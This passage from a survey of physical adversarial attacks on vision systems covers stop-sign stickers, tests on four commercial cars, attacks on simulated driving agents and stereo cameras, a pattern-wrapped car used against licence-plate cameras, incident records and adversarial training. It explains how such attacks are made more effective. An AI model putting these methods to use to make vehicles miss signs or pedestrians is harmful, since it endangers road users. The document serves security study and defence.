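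The frame-by-frame figures were also less impressive than they looked. The 71 percent is the average for Eykholt and colleagues' attack on YOLO v2 over all nine stretches. Much of that apparent success came from the five stretches beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 never found an ordinary stop sign either. Over the four nearer stretches, it missed the altered sign in 35 percent of frames on average and the ordinary one in 24 percent.

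Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole driving system. As a car approaches a sign, the sign's apparent size grows slowly at first and quickly once it is near, so at constant speed the number of frames in which it has size s is proportional to 1/s². The researchers weighted the sizes accordingly, whereas earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for all sizes equally. They also left out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time, since hiding the sign there gains the attacker nothing.

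With both changes, the attacks hid the sign in an average of 73 percent of frames, up from 55 percent, and the car ran the stop sign in about 70 percent of drives, up from zero. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 succeeded in all ten drives at 56 km/h but in only one of ten at 40 km/h, and that one success required a further adjustment to the pattern. A slower car can start braking closer to the sign, so its detector gets more close-up frames, in which the sign is hardest to hide.

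The original result of zero therefore applied to attacks that ignored the car's braking distance, and it also depended on the tracker. When the researchers gave the tracker Apollo's settings and the car braked gently, the old attack on YOLO v5 succeeded in 20 percent of drives at 56 km/h. With the settings of Autoware, another open-source driving system, it succeeded in 50 percent. When the car braked hard, both rates fell to zero.

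Deleting detections at random probably made the attacks look weaker than they were. Suppose an attack hides the sign in 60 percent of frames, and each frame is independent. The chance that a given frame starts a run of six misses, enough for Apollo's tracker to drop the sign, is about 5 percent. The slowest tracker in the study to drop a sign needed 40 misses in a row, and the chance of that is about one in a billion. On a real road, misses come in clusters, so long runs are much more common.

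Pedestrians were in more danger than the stop-sign results suggest. Wang and colleagues tested an adversarial T-shirt from earlier research by adding its pattern to real footage in software. The simulated car hit the wearer in 47 percent of drives with the original pattern and in 82 percent with a redesigned one. The car relied on its camera alone, so these figures are weak evidence of how a vehicle that also has radar would perform.

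*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to test attacks on actual hardware. It also cites an attack by Sato and colleagues that did affect a whole system, in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring software steer out of the lane before a driver could react.

### Four cars on a parking roof

The group behind the 2023 simulations next tested four commercially sold car models, borrowed or rented, from the 2023 and 2024 model years for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The group agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the four, but named five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

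They had no access to the cars' software, so they built their patterns on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues that had reportedly fooled one unnamed commercial vehicle. Building three attacks on two detectors gave six patterns for each type of sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack and, with six patterns for each, 30 combinations.

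The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), starting about 50 metres away. They ran the tests on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign, where the new limit begins.

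Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect in any of their three drives. The other two worked every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6 percent in the original papers. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car labeled C2. One used Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, which in the original experiment had hidden a sign from a detector they weren't designed to fool in only 18.9 percent of outdoor frames. The other used Zhao and colleagues' attack. Jia and colleagues' attack, which had the highest reported transfer rate at 89.8 percent, fooled none of the four cars.

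| Car and function | Patterns that hid the sign, out of six | Sign still stored after 60 seconds out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop signs | 0 | No |
| C2, stop signs | 2 | Yes |
| C2, speed limits | 0 | Yes |
| C3, speed limits | 0 | Yes |
| C4, speed limits | 0 | Yes |

C2's result is alarming for the car's owners because someone with two free detectors and a printer, and no knowledge of the car's software, could reliably stop it from displaying a stop sign. The same car's speed-limit function resisted all six patterns. The researchers suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the two functions differently, but they could not check this from outside. They also measured only what the car displayed. A driver watching the road can still read the sign, but a car that brakes by itself for stop signs would lose its signal to brake.

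### The memory for signs

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. The researchers parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot where the sign had stood. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present in every trial. Ordinary object tracking keeps an object for about three seconds at most after it disappears from view, so these cars must store the sign with its location and clear it only when they pass that location.

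Storing signs makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. To hide a real sign, an attacker has to prevent its detection at every moment of the approach, because a single detection puts it in memory. To make a false sign appear, the attacker needs only one detection. If the approach contains m such moments and the attack succeeds at moment j with probability f(j), then, assuming the moments are independent:

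P(hiding succeeds) = f(1) × f(2) × … × f(m)

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m))

Over 30 moments, a hiding attack that has a 90 percent chance of working at each moment, and must work at all of them, succeeds with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. An appearing attack that has only a 10 percent chance at each moment, but needs to work just once, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. By the usual measure, the average success rate over frames, the first attack scores nine times as high as the second.

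The calculation assumes independence for illustration, as the one for the majority vote did. If all 30 moments went the same way, the hiding attack would succeed 90 percent of the time and the appearing attack 10 percent. The results also depend on the number of moments, which equals the distance over which the car can detect the sign, divided by the car's speed and by the time it needs to store a detection. One second was enough for storage in the experiments, but the true minimum may be much shorter. A car that covers the last 30 metres at 40 km/h passes through 30 moments if storage takes about 0.09 seconds, but only about three if it takes a full second. With three independent moments, the hiding attack succeeds 73 percent of the time and the appearing attack 27 percent.

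The researchers averaged over this uncertainty, using storage times from 0.05 seconds to one second and speeds from 40 to 56 km/h. They recalculated the published attacks' success rates from new outdoor measurements. Even with white-box access, the rate for Eykholt and colleagues' attack fell from 56.8 percent of frames to 6.6 percent of approaches. Jia and colleagues' fell from 47.5 to 5.2 percent, and Zhao and colleagues' from 87.1 to 45.1 percent. When the patterns had to transfer to six other detectors, the average fell from 39.1 percent of frames to 12.6 percent of approaches. By the same calculation, an appearing attack that Zhao and colleagues had also published succeeded in 87.6 percent of approaches with white-box access and 64.2 percent when it had to transfer.

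Memory is unlikely to be the main reason the four cars resisted, though the researchers call it a potential major factor. C1 resisted every pattern without memory, and the only car that failed, C2, has it. Another likely explanation is that the manufacturers' detectors differ too much from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN for the patterns to transfer. The researchers tried only hiding attacks on the cars, so their calculation that appearing attacks are more dangerous is untested on these four models.

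If the prediction holds, a defence for a car with sign memory has to restore detection at only one moment of the approach to defeat a hiding attack, but it has to work at every moment to defeat an appearing attack. In an appearing attack, even a small remaining error rate per frame can add up to a near-certain false sign.

### Driving agents in simulation

Some newer driving software has no separate sign detector to attack. Engineers train these end-to-end agents as one network, from the sensors to the planned route, and errors spread through it in ways that are hard to trace. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two such agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the driving simulator CARLA, partly to motivate their own attack detector. Both agents combine camera images with distance measurements from a laser scanner (lidar), which the researchers did not attack.

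One attack blurred the camera images, imitating the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser. Another added coloured stripes like those caused by electromagnetic interference. The third added ghost objects, with an ε of 4 or 8 brightness levels. It was the only one within the small per-pixel limits that most adversarial training uses. The researchers altered every frame, every fourth frame, or every eleventh frame (about twice a second).

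CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route that the agent completes, multiplied by a factor for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light. An agent that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 36. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100. Interfuser scored 74.2 because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

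Blurring every frame brought the scores down to 0.1 and 1.5. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck. Blurring two frames a second cut its score to 36, while Interfuser scored 70. With the ghost objects, Transfuser scored between 1 and 60, and Interfuser between 35 and 70. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's better results to a final safety step that restricts the network's commands, which also makes it slow in normal driving.

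These scores are too noisy to rank the attacks precisely. All come from one route of 1,130 metres, apparently with a single drive per setting, and one collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40 points. The strongest stripes stopped Transfuser almost immediately when they appeared in every frame, but did no damage when they appeared in every fourth frame. Interfuser scored a perfect 100 under three of the nine stripe settings, higher than its score without an attack. With an ε of 4, ghost objects harmed Transfuser more when they appeared in every fourth frame than when they appeared in every frame.

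The general decline is still hard to dismiss, since 31 of the 36 attacked drives scored below the agent's own baseline. Both agents did worse even though their lidar was intact. A second sensor, which engineers often cite as a reason not to worry about camera attacks, protects a car only if the software has learned to rely on it when the camera is wrong.

### False distances from a pair of cameras

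Many robots and some cars estimate distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. A point in the scene falls at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the difference d, measured in pixels, gives the distance Z:

Z = f·B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. To measure d, the software has to match each patch of the left image with the same patch in the right one. With regular stripes, several matches look almost equally good. If f is 700 pixels and B is 12 centimetres, a car 10 metres away has a d of 8.4 pixels. If the software picks a stripe three pixels off, the car seems to be 7.4 metres away when d is too large and 15.6 metres away when d is too small.

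Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns. They traced the weakness to how the cameras sample the scene into pixels and how the software calibrates the two images. They found it in two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and Intel's RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer.

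Bhupathiraju and colleagues also tested the attack on a real vehicle. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle at a controlled test site. This made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. Half a second of the pattern was enough to trigger emergency braking in what they call a popular autonomous driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

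This is stronger evidence than a count of misread frames, because the error affected the car's braking. As with the appearing attacks on sign memory, a brief success is enough. Making an obstacle seem farther away could be worse than causing a false stop, since a 20-metre error might make a car travelling at 40 km/h start braking 1.8 seconds too late.

The attack requires no machine learning, and the pattern is not optimised against a particular model. Ordinary fences can cause the same error, so it is a safety problem even without an attacker. Existing defences did not stop the attack. The researchers' remedy for the matching algorithms detects when several matches are nearly tied and suppresses the unreliable distance. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says the team preferred to fix the cause rather than train models on more examples of bad patterns.

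### The wrapped Toyota

Flock Safety supplies American police with roadside cameras that read licence plates and record a vehicle's make, colour and visible details such as roof racks and stickers. On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a chaotic printed pattern drove past one of these cameras. The pattern came from noRecognition, a project by the security researcher Bill Swearingen that also puts such patterns on clothing. The channel Donut Media helped to stage the test.

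Swearingen said afterwards, "We proved it was effective," according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). He said he had run about 31 million tests over the past year and that his patterns defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, some of them used in systems associated with Flock. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) reported that the camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car. It added that this was a single test and that the video was not yet out.

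The video showed a much narrower success. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras, If You Turn Your Car Into A Blindfold* (2026) reports that the camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90 percent confidence. It still detected the car when the pattern covered the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered the windows as well. Swearingen says that a Flock camera saves no photograph when its confidence is below 75 percent, which would explain this result, but that threshold is his claim and not a published specification.

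The test showed only that one camera failed to respond to one car with its bodywork and windows covered. The pattern may have contributed little. Windows are among the most recognisable parts of a car, so covering them with plain vinyl might have worked just as well. Thys and colleagues addressed the same problem in their pedestrian test by comparing their patch with a square of random noise. The equivalent here would have been a Yaris wrapped in an ordinary print, windows included.

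The wrap also blocks the driver's view through the windows and makes the car easy for police to spot, even in a full car park. The security company Bitdefender notes that the pattern leaves the number plate uncovered, because obscuring a plate is illegal, so anyone looking at ordinary footage could still read it.

### How far product tests reach

A successful attack on a product is direct evidence that the product is vulnerable. Even with a small sample, the C2 result matters to C2's owners because it shows that a pattern built without access to the car can disable one of its functions. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a product is safe. C3 and C4 recognised the printed signs, but those signs were built using two public detectors, and an attacker with a different detector or a copy of the manufacturer's software might do better.

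Another weakness is that each pattern was tested in only three drives. An attack that hid the sign in half of all drives would still fail all three one time in eight, so a few of the 28 patterns that appeared useless could be moderately effective. The researchers reply that each drive already gives the car many chances to detect the sign, and that more drives would have taken so long that the light would have changed.

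The low speed probably also made the hiding attacks look weaker. A car takes more than 20 seconds to cover 50 metres at 8 km/h, but less than four at 48 km/h. Each extra second gives a car with sign memory another chance to store the sign, so the same patterns might succeed more often at normal speeds for approaching a junction.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They got this figure by adding up all the cars sold by the five candidate brands, including one they did not test, which in effect assumes that each brand uses the same system in every model. Tests on four cars are not enough to support that assumption. C2 may also no longer have the weakness, since manufacturers change suppliers and update software, and the researchers reported their findings to all four manufacturers, but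 outsiders cannot check because C2's name is secret.

The 6.67 percent is a share of the combinations the researchers chose to test, so it depends on that selection. With the same patterns, the success rate would have been 33 percent if they had tested only C2's stop-sign function and zero if they had left out C2.

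## Incident records and surveys of practitioners

The tests on car C2 showed that a stranger could use printed material to stop the car from displaying a stop sign, but they could not show whether anyone would try.

### Attacks on record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) searched the database and found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example.

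For *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen (2024) searched more widely. In November 2023 they checked six databases, two of them on cybersecurity in general, for reliably reported events in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI part of a system and caused demonstrable harm. Six events met all their criteria. Most did not involve vision. In one, for example, Twitter users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting hate speech.

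Two of the six involved images. In one, fraudsters got past the face recognition of a Chinese tax system. In the other, TikTok users uploaded many different versions of a suicide video to get it past the platform's automatic moderation. The TikTok case is closer to an adversarial example, because a viewer would recognise the video in any version, but the target was a content filter, not a system in a car or at a checkpoint.

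Another 27 events met three criteria fully and the fourth in part. Most of these were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. A crash traced to an adversarial example would have met all four criteria, but the six events that did include no such crash. However, neither study searched the crash reports that road-safety regulators collect, where such a crash would be most likely to appear.

The best-known attack on a commercial car shows how the databases treat demonstrations. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that it could mislead the lane recognition of Tesla's Autopilot. According to one headline, three small stickers could send the car into the wrong lane. Tesla questioned whether the attack was practical. The case was once classed as an incident, but the entry *Tesla Autopilot's Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* has since been downgraded to an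 "issue". The editors of the AI Incident Database (2022) explained that the reports described projected rather than real-world harms.

MITRE, an American non-profit, separates exercises from incidents in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one ATLAS case, MITRE's own testers carried out a physical attack on a commercial face identification service, according to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*.

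### Fraud against face checks

Prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people over the Chinese tax fraud. The fraudsters bought high-definition photographs and personal data on an online black market, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. They animated the photographs so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, according to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*. They then hijacked the camera feed so that the facial recognition system received these videos instead of live video, and used the access to issue fake invoices through a shell company.

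The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023) puts the proceeds of the fraud at $77 million. The South China Morning Post reports that the fake invoices totaled US$76.2 million, so the fraudsters may have made much less.

AVID files the case under "Adversarial Example", but it does not fit the usual definition. The video showed the face of the person whose identity the fraudsters were using, and a clerk watching it might well have accepted it too. The check for a living person in front of the camera failed, but the software matched the face correctly, so adversarial training would not have helped.

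Later cases follow the same pattern. A court in Nanjing convicted a man in October 2024 of using face-swap software against a financial platform, according to the AI Incident Database's entry *Purported Face-Swap Technology Reportedly Used to Circumvent Financial Platform's Facial Recognition Security*. He obtained more than 1.95 million items of personal data and got into 23 victims' payment accounts, though prosecutors said he breached only one platform. The same month, security researchers identified ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals that produces forged identity documents and matching selfie videos. ATLAS lists it as an incident, according to PromptRiskDB. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) predicts better face swaps and more fraud of this kind within 12 to 15 months.

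The OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) records that local government employees in Wenzhou wore paper masks printed with their colleagues' faces to clock in for them. People will clearly attack a vision system when they gain something from it, whether that is millions of dollars or time off for a colleague. The attackers in all these cases presented someone else's face, and none is known to have used a pattern optimised against the model.

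### What the databases may miss

Tuovinen and Halunen assume that their search missed some incidents, either because no database contained them or because the search terms did not match. They also found the databases inconsistent. Some AVID entries contained only placeholder text, and one described a different case from the one in its title. Better records can help reduce harm. The position paper *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) credits the rigorous study of aviation incidents with reducing casualties over time.

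Nobody knows what fraction of attacks on cars reach an incident database, and the number that could go unrecorded depends heavily on that rate. As a rough calculation, suppose each attack has a 5 percent chance of being recorded, independently of the others. The chance that none is recorded is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 percent, after 14 attacks, and about 5 percent after 58. An empty record would then be compatible with a few dozen attacks, but hardly with hundreds. If only one attack in a thousand were recorded, there would be the same 5 percent chance of an empty record after about 3,000 attacks.

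Under-reporting probably varies a great deal between uses. A burglar missed by a detector sets off no alarm, and even if the owner later discovers the burglary, there is no sign that a pattern on the burglar's jacket fooled the detector. A serious crash brings police, insurers and lawyers, and any stickers on a road sign would still be there when they arrived, though a light pulsed at the camera lens would leave no trace. Under-reporting could therefore conceal many successful evasions of surveillance, but it is a less convincing explanation for the lack of reported crashes caused by attacks.

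### Shirts and plate covers

There is at least clear demand for ways to evade cameras. Schappert (2026) reports in *Fighting Flock* that opponents of Flock's roadside cameras are trying methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. The wrapped Toyota is part of the same movement.

In response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station in Berlin, the artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt covered in blurry green and pink shapes. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt in front of a demonstration camera. The box labelled "PERSON" disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away.

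Weckert developed the pattern by testing it against YOLO running on his own camera. He changed its colours and rotated parts of it, checking the detector's confidence score for a person after each change, and he describes the method as "gradient ascent". If that description is accurate, at least one person outside a research laboratory does compute gradients to evade surveillance, though the procedure also sounds like trial and error.

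This is fairly strong evidence of motive, since people spend time and money on hiding from cameras, some of them openly and as a political protest. It is much weaker evidence that they succeed. Weckert does not know which software the Berlin police use, so he can't say whether the shirt works at the station. Koebler mentions no comparison with an ordinary shirt held up in the same way, and he notes that many older anti-surveillance designs have stopped working as the software has improved. Weckert plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO.

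The motive also doesn't carry over to roads. Someone who hides from a police camera gains privacy, or escapes arrest, while someone who makes a stranger's car run a stop sign gains nothing comparable. (Whether the law should help the police make their cameras harder to evade is a separate question.)

### What practitioners report

For a 2020 paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. They asked each organisation which single attack on machine learning would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world. (The published counts add up to 29, so one of them must be slightly off.)

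The zero is weak evidence about driving, because the organisations had no cars or drones, as Kumar and colleagues suggest. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity companies. The study is more informative about whether victims would notice an attack. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on those systems. One analyst said of adversarial attacks, "This looks futuristic," and was more worried about fraudulent emails.

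Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3 percent, said yes. The researchers found that only five of the descriptions concerned attacks on machine learning itself. Most of the others were too vague to classify or described ordinary problems such as data breaches and stolen computing power.

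Three of the five were evasion attacks, the category that includes adversarial examples. One involved job applicants gaming a recruitment system. The other two involved autonomous vehicles, where image recognition errors had led to dangerous path planning. Both respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose, so the survey does not supply the evidence that the databases lack. It is also a poor guide to how common such failures or attacks are, because the researchers recruited largely through their own contacts and online communities, and only about eight respondents worked for organisations specialising in computer vision.

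Practitioners who thought evasion irrelevant to their work mostly said that an attacker could not access the input data (11 replies) or that the attack did not fit their use of AI (10). Seven doubted that anyone would have a motive. The first reason does not apply to a car's camera, because an attacker can place an object beside the road for it to film.

More recent evidence is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security (p = 0.017 for education and 0.035 for work experience) but not with a background in machine learning. With six such tests, neither security result would be significant after the usual correction for multiple testing, which lowers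 the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. Four of the eight participants who had worked with neural networks saw potential security problems in convolutional networks, which developers often use for vision.

If the association is real, opinion surveys are hard to use as evidence that attacks are either common or rare. People who build vision models may worry too little because they know little about attackers, while security specialists may worry too much because their job is to think about attackers.

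### Why attackers choose simpler means

Besides under-reporting, an obvious explanation for the empty record is that easier methods work. Gilmer and colleagues make this point about several proposed attacks. An attacker can knock a stop sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets gains little from a number plate that only software misreads, because a person may check the photograph. Clear spray that overexposes the plate, or fake mud, prevents the person from reading it too.

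Recorded crimes fit this view. Fraudsters at cash machines in Taiwan commonly just covered their faces, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition at ATMs Reduces Fraud in Taiwan* (2026). Police and banks responded with software that flags customers whose faces are obscured, and fraud fell significantly.

A model trained to resist small perturbations may still fail against a crude attack. Gilmer and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence on MNIST. When they changed only the background of each image, with no limit on the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a single line across each digit at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the model. Half the time, this caused an error within six tries.

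Apruzzese and colleagues looked for sophisticated attackers in data from a working product. A security company gave them about 9,000 phishing web pages that its deep-learning detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. The great majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that have been around for decades. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

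The phishing data, however, contain only pages about which the detector was unsure. A good adversarial example often makes a model confidently wrong, and a page that fooled the detector completely would never have reached the researchers. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their broader claim that real attackers use simple tactics is easier to defend, and they point to abundant evidence for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the lack of any known case in network intrusion.

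### Reasons to prepare anyway

Gilmer and colleagues concede that a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work longer before anyone notices. A road crew will replace a missing stop sign once somebody reports it, but stickers that look like graffiti could stay up for months. Other drivers would still stop at a stickered sign, so an attacker could single out cars with one manufacturer's software.

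Physical attacks are hard to make subtle, since most printed patterns are conspicuous. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that when someone wears a printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition, any guard can see that they are trying to hide. An attacker could more plausibly deny intent with a discoloured edge on a sign, or a small piece of metal in a suitcase, than with a shirt with a chaotic pattern.

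An adversarial pattern is also repeatable. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer's paper, disagreed with its view that a model with fewer errors overall is generally harder to attack. He argued that security depends more on whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it and transfer it to other models. Someone could publish a pattern that works on a popular car, and anyone could print it. So far this concern is limited to individual car models. A bag over the sign works on all four of the commercial cars, but most of the patterns tried on them never worked.

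Another reply is that safety engineering prepares for rare events when they are severe enough. Cars of the same model share the same software, so one weakness could affect thousands of them at once, whereas one driver's inattention would not. But this argument requires at least a rough probability, and neither the databases nor the surveys provide one. The argument also applies equally to a missing sign. A map of stop sign locations would help against stickers, bags and storms, while adversarial training could help only against stickers.

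The defence may also cause more errors when there is no attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack more likely to succeed. The more clean accuracy the defence loses, the more common real attacks must be for it to be worth using.

Defenders of worst-case testing can also argue that it exposes unintended failures, and the evidence for this is better. An ordinary fence can mislead a stereo camera just as a projected pattern does. Shops sell T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so a pedestrian wearing one may accidentally cause an appearing attack. The two vehicle failures in Grosse and colleagues' survey apparently happened without an attacker.

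The unintended failures a test finds depend on its perturbation set, though. Aligned changes within a small ε almost never arise by chance, so a model that resists them may still fail when there is glare or an object is in an unusual place. Gilmer and colleagues mention work in which moving an object around in the background sometimes made a detector miss other objects. This reply therefore supports testing with a wide range of difficult scenes more than it supports training against small perturbations.

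Raff and colleagues suggest that attackers choose the easiest route, so as defenders close the easy ones, an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest one left. Past attacks can't confirm or rule out this prediction. Taiwan's cash machines have already made covering one's face less useful, which makes a pattern that leaves the face visible more useful to attackers. The history of face checks only partly supports the prediction. When simple photographs stopped working, criminals did move on to something more sophisticated, but they chose animated photographs and face swaps over optimised patterns.

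Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks and concluded that most organisations would do better to change the system around the model. For the tax office, they suggest fingerprints or registration in person. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They also found few alternatives to a robust model for an antivirus program, because anyone could buy it and take it apart to find its weaknesses. Border checkpoints fall under the exception for governments, and a car maker is in much the same position as the antivirus company, since it sells a copy of its vision model with every car.

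## How adversarial training works

Developers who use adversarial training try to harden a vision model by attacking it throughout its training. They can't rely on secrecy to protect a model that is sold with every car. Researchers tried adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method as early as 2014. Most later work builds on the version by Mądry and colleagues, who defined what a robust model should achieve, then looked for a way to train one.

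### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here L(θ, x, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with the correct label y, and E stands for the average over images and labels. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

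min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the perturbation set, and δ is a change within it. Training is the outer minimum, which finds the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to each image. The attack is the inner maximum. The attacker moves second, with full knowledge of the weights, and can choose a different change for every image.

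A low value of this objective would guarantee robustness to the permitted changes. If the worst-case loss on an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the network assigns the correct label a probability above one half under every permitted change, so none of them can fool it. However, the change that causes the worst-case loss is hard to find.

### One update by hand

For a linear model, the worst-case perturbation can be calculated without a search. For example, a logistic model with two input features and labels +1 and −1 has the margin y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), which is positive when the model is right, and the loss ln(1 + e^(−margin)). With weights w = (2, −1), input x = (0.3, 0.2) and label y = +1, the margin on the unperturbed input is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.40.

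With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the first feature, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. The input becomes (0.2, 0.3) and the margin falls to 0.10. For an example labelled +1, a training step with a learning rate of 1 adds (1 − p) times the input to the weights. An ordinary step uses the clean input, while an adversarial step uses the altered one.

| | Ordinary step | Adversarial step |
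|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| 1 − p | 0.401 | 0.475 |
| New weights | (2.120, −0.920) | (2.095, −0.857) |
| New clean margin | 0.452 | 0.457 |
| New worst-case margin | 0.148 | 0.162 |

The ordinary and adversarial steps both help, but the adversarial one helps more. About 0.010 of the 0.014 difference arises because the model takes a larger step on the altered input, which is harder. A higher learning rate would have the same effect in ordinary training. The rest comes from the direction of the step. An attacker can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum rises from 3 to 3.040 after the ordinary step but falls to 2.952 after the adversarial one. The effect of this difference in direction accumulates over thousands of updates.

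The clean margin also rises more after the adversarial step, but an example with only one input can't show the method's drawback, which is that the new weights may misclassify other inputs.

### Danskin's theorem and its gaps

The adversarial step treated the attacker's choice as fixed, although the attacker may respond to new weights with a different change. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, explains when this is allowed. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S. If the loss is smooth enough and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

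∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where both gradients are with respect to θ, and the one on the right holds δ* constant. When the weights move slightly, the best attack may move slightly too, but since δ* was already the best choice, that shift has almost no effect on the loss. The developer can therefore find the worst image and then train on it as if it were an ordinary one.

Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their loss has kinks, which Mądry and colleagues reasonably dismiss because training almost never lands exactly on one. A more serious problem is that finding the true maximum is computationally intractable in general, so PGD finds a local one instead. As Mądry and colleagues point out, a step based on a local maximum still lowers the loss at that particular adversarial example, but the same image may have other adversarial examples, and the step can raise the loss at those.

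They also stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that the gradient at any maximum gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed that this is false in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher gives a simple counterexample in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Suppose the model has a single weight θ, the loss is θδ, and the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0 it is zero, its minimum, and every δ is equally good for the attacker. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so training lowers θ to, say, −0.1. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises to 0.1.

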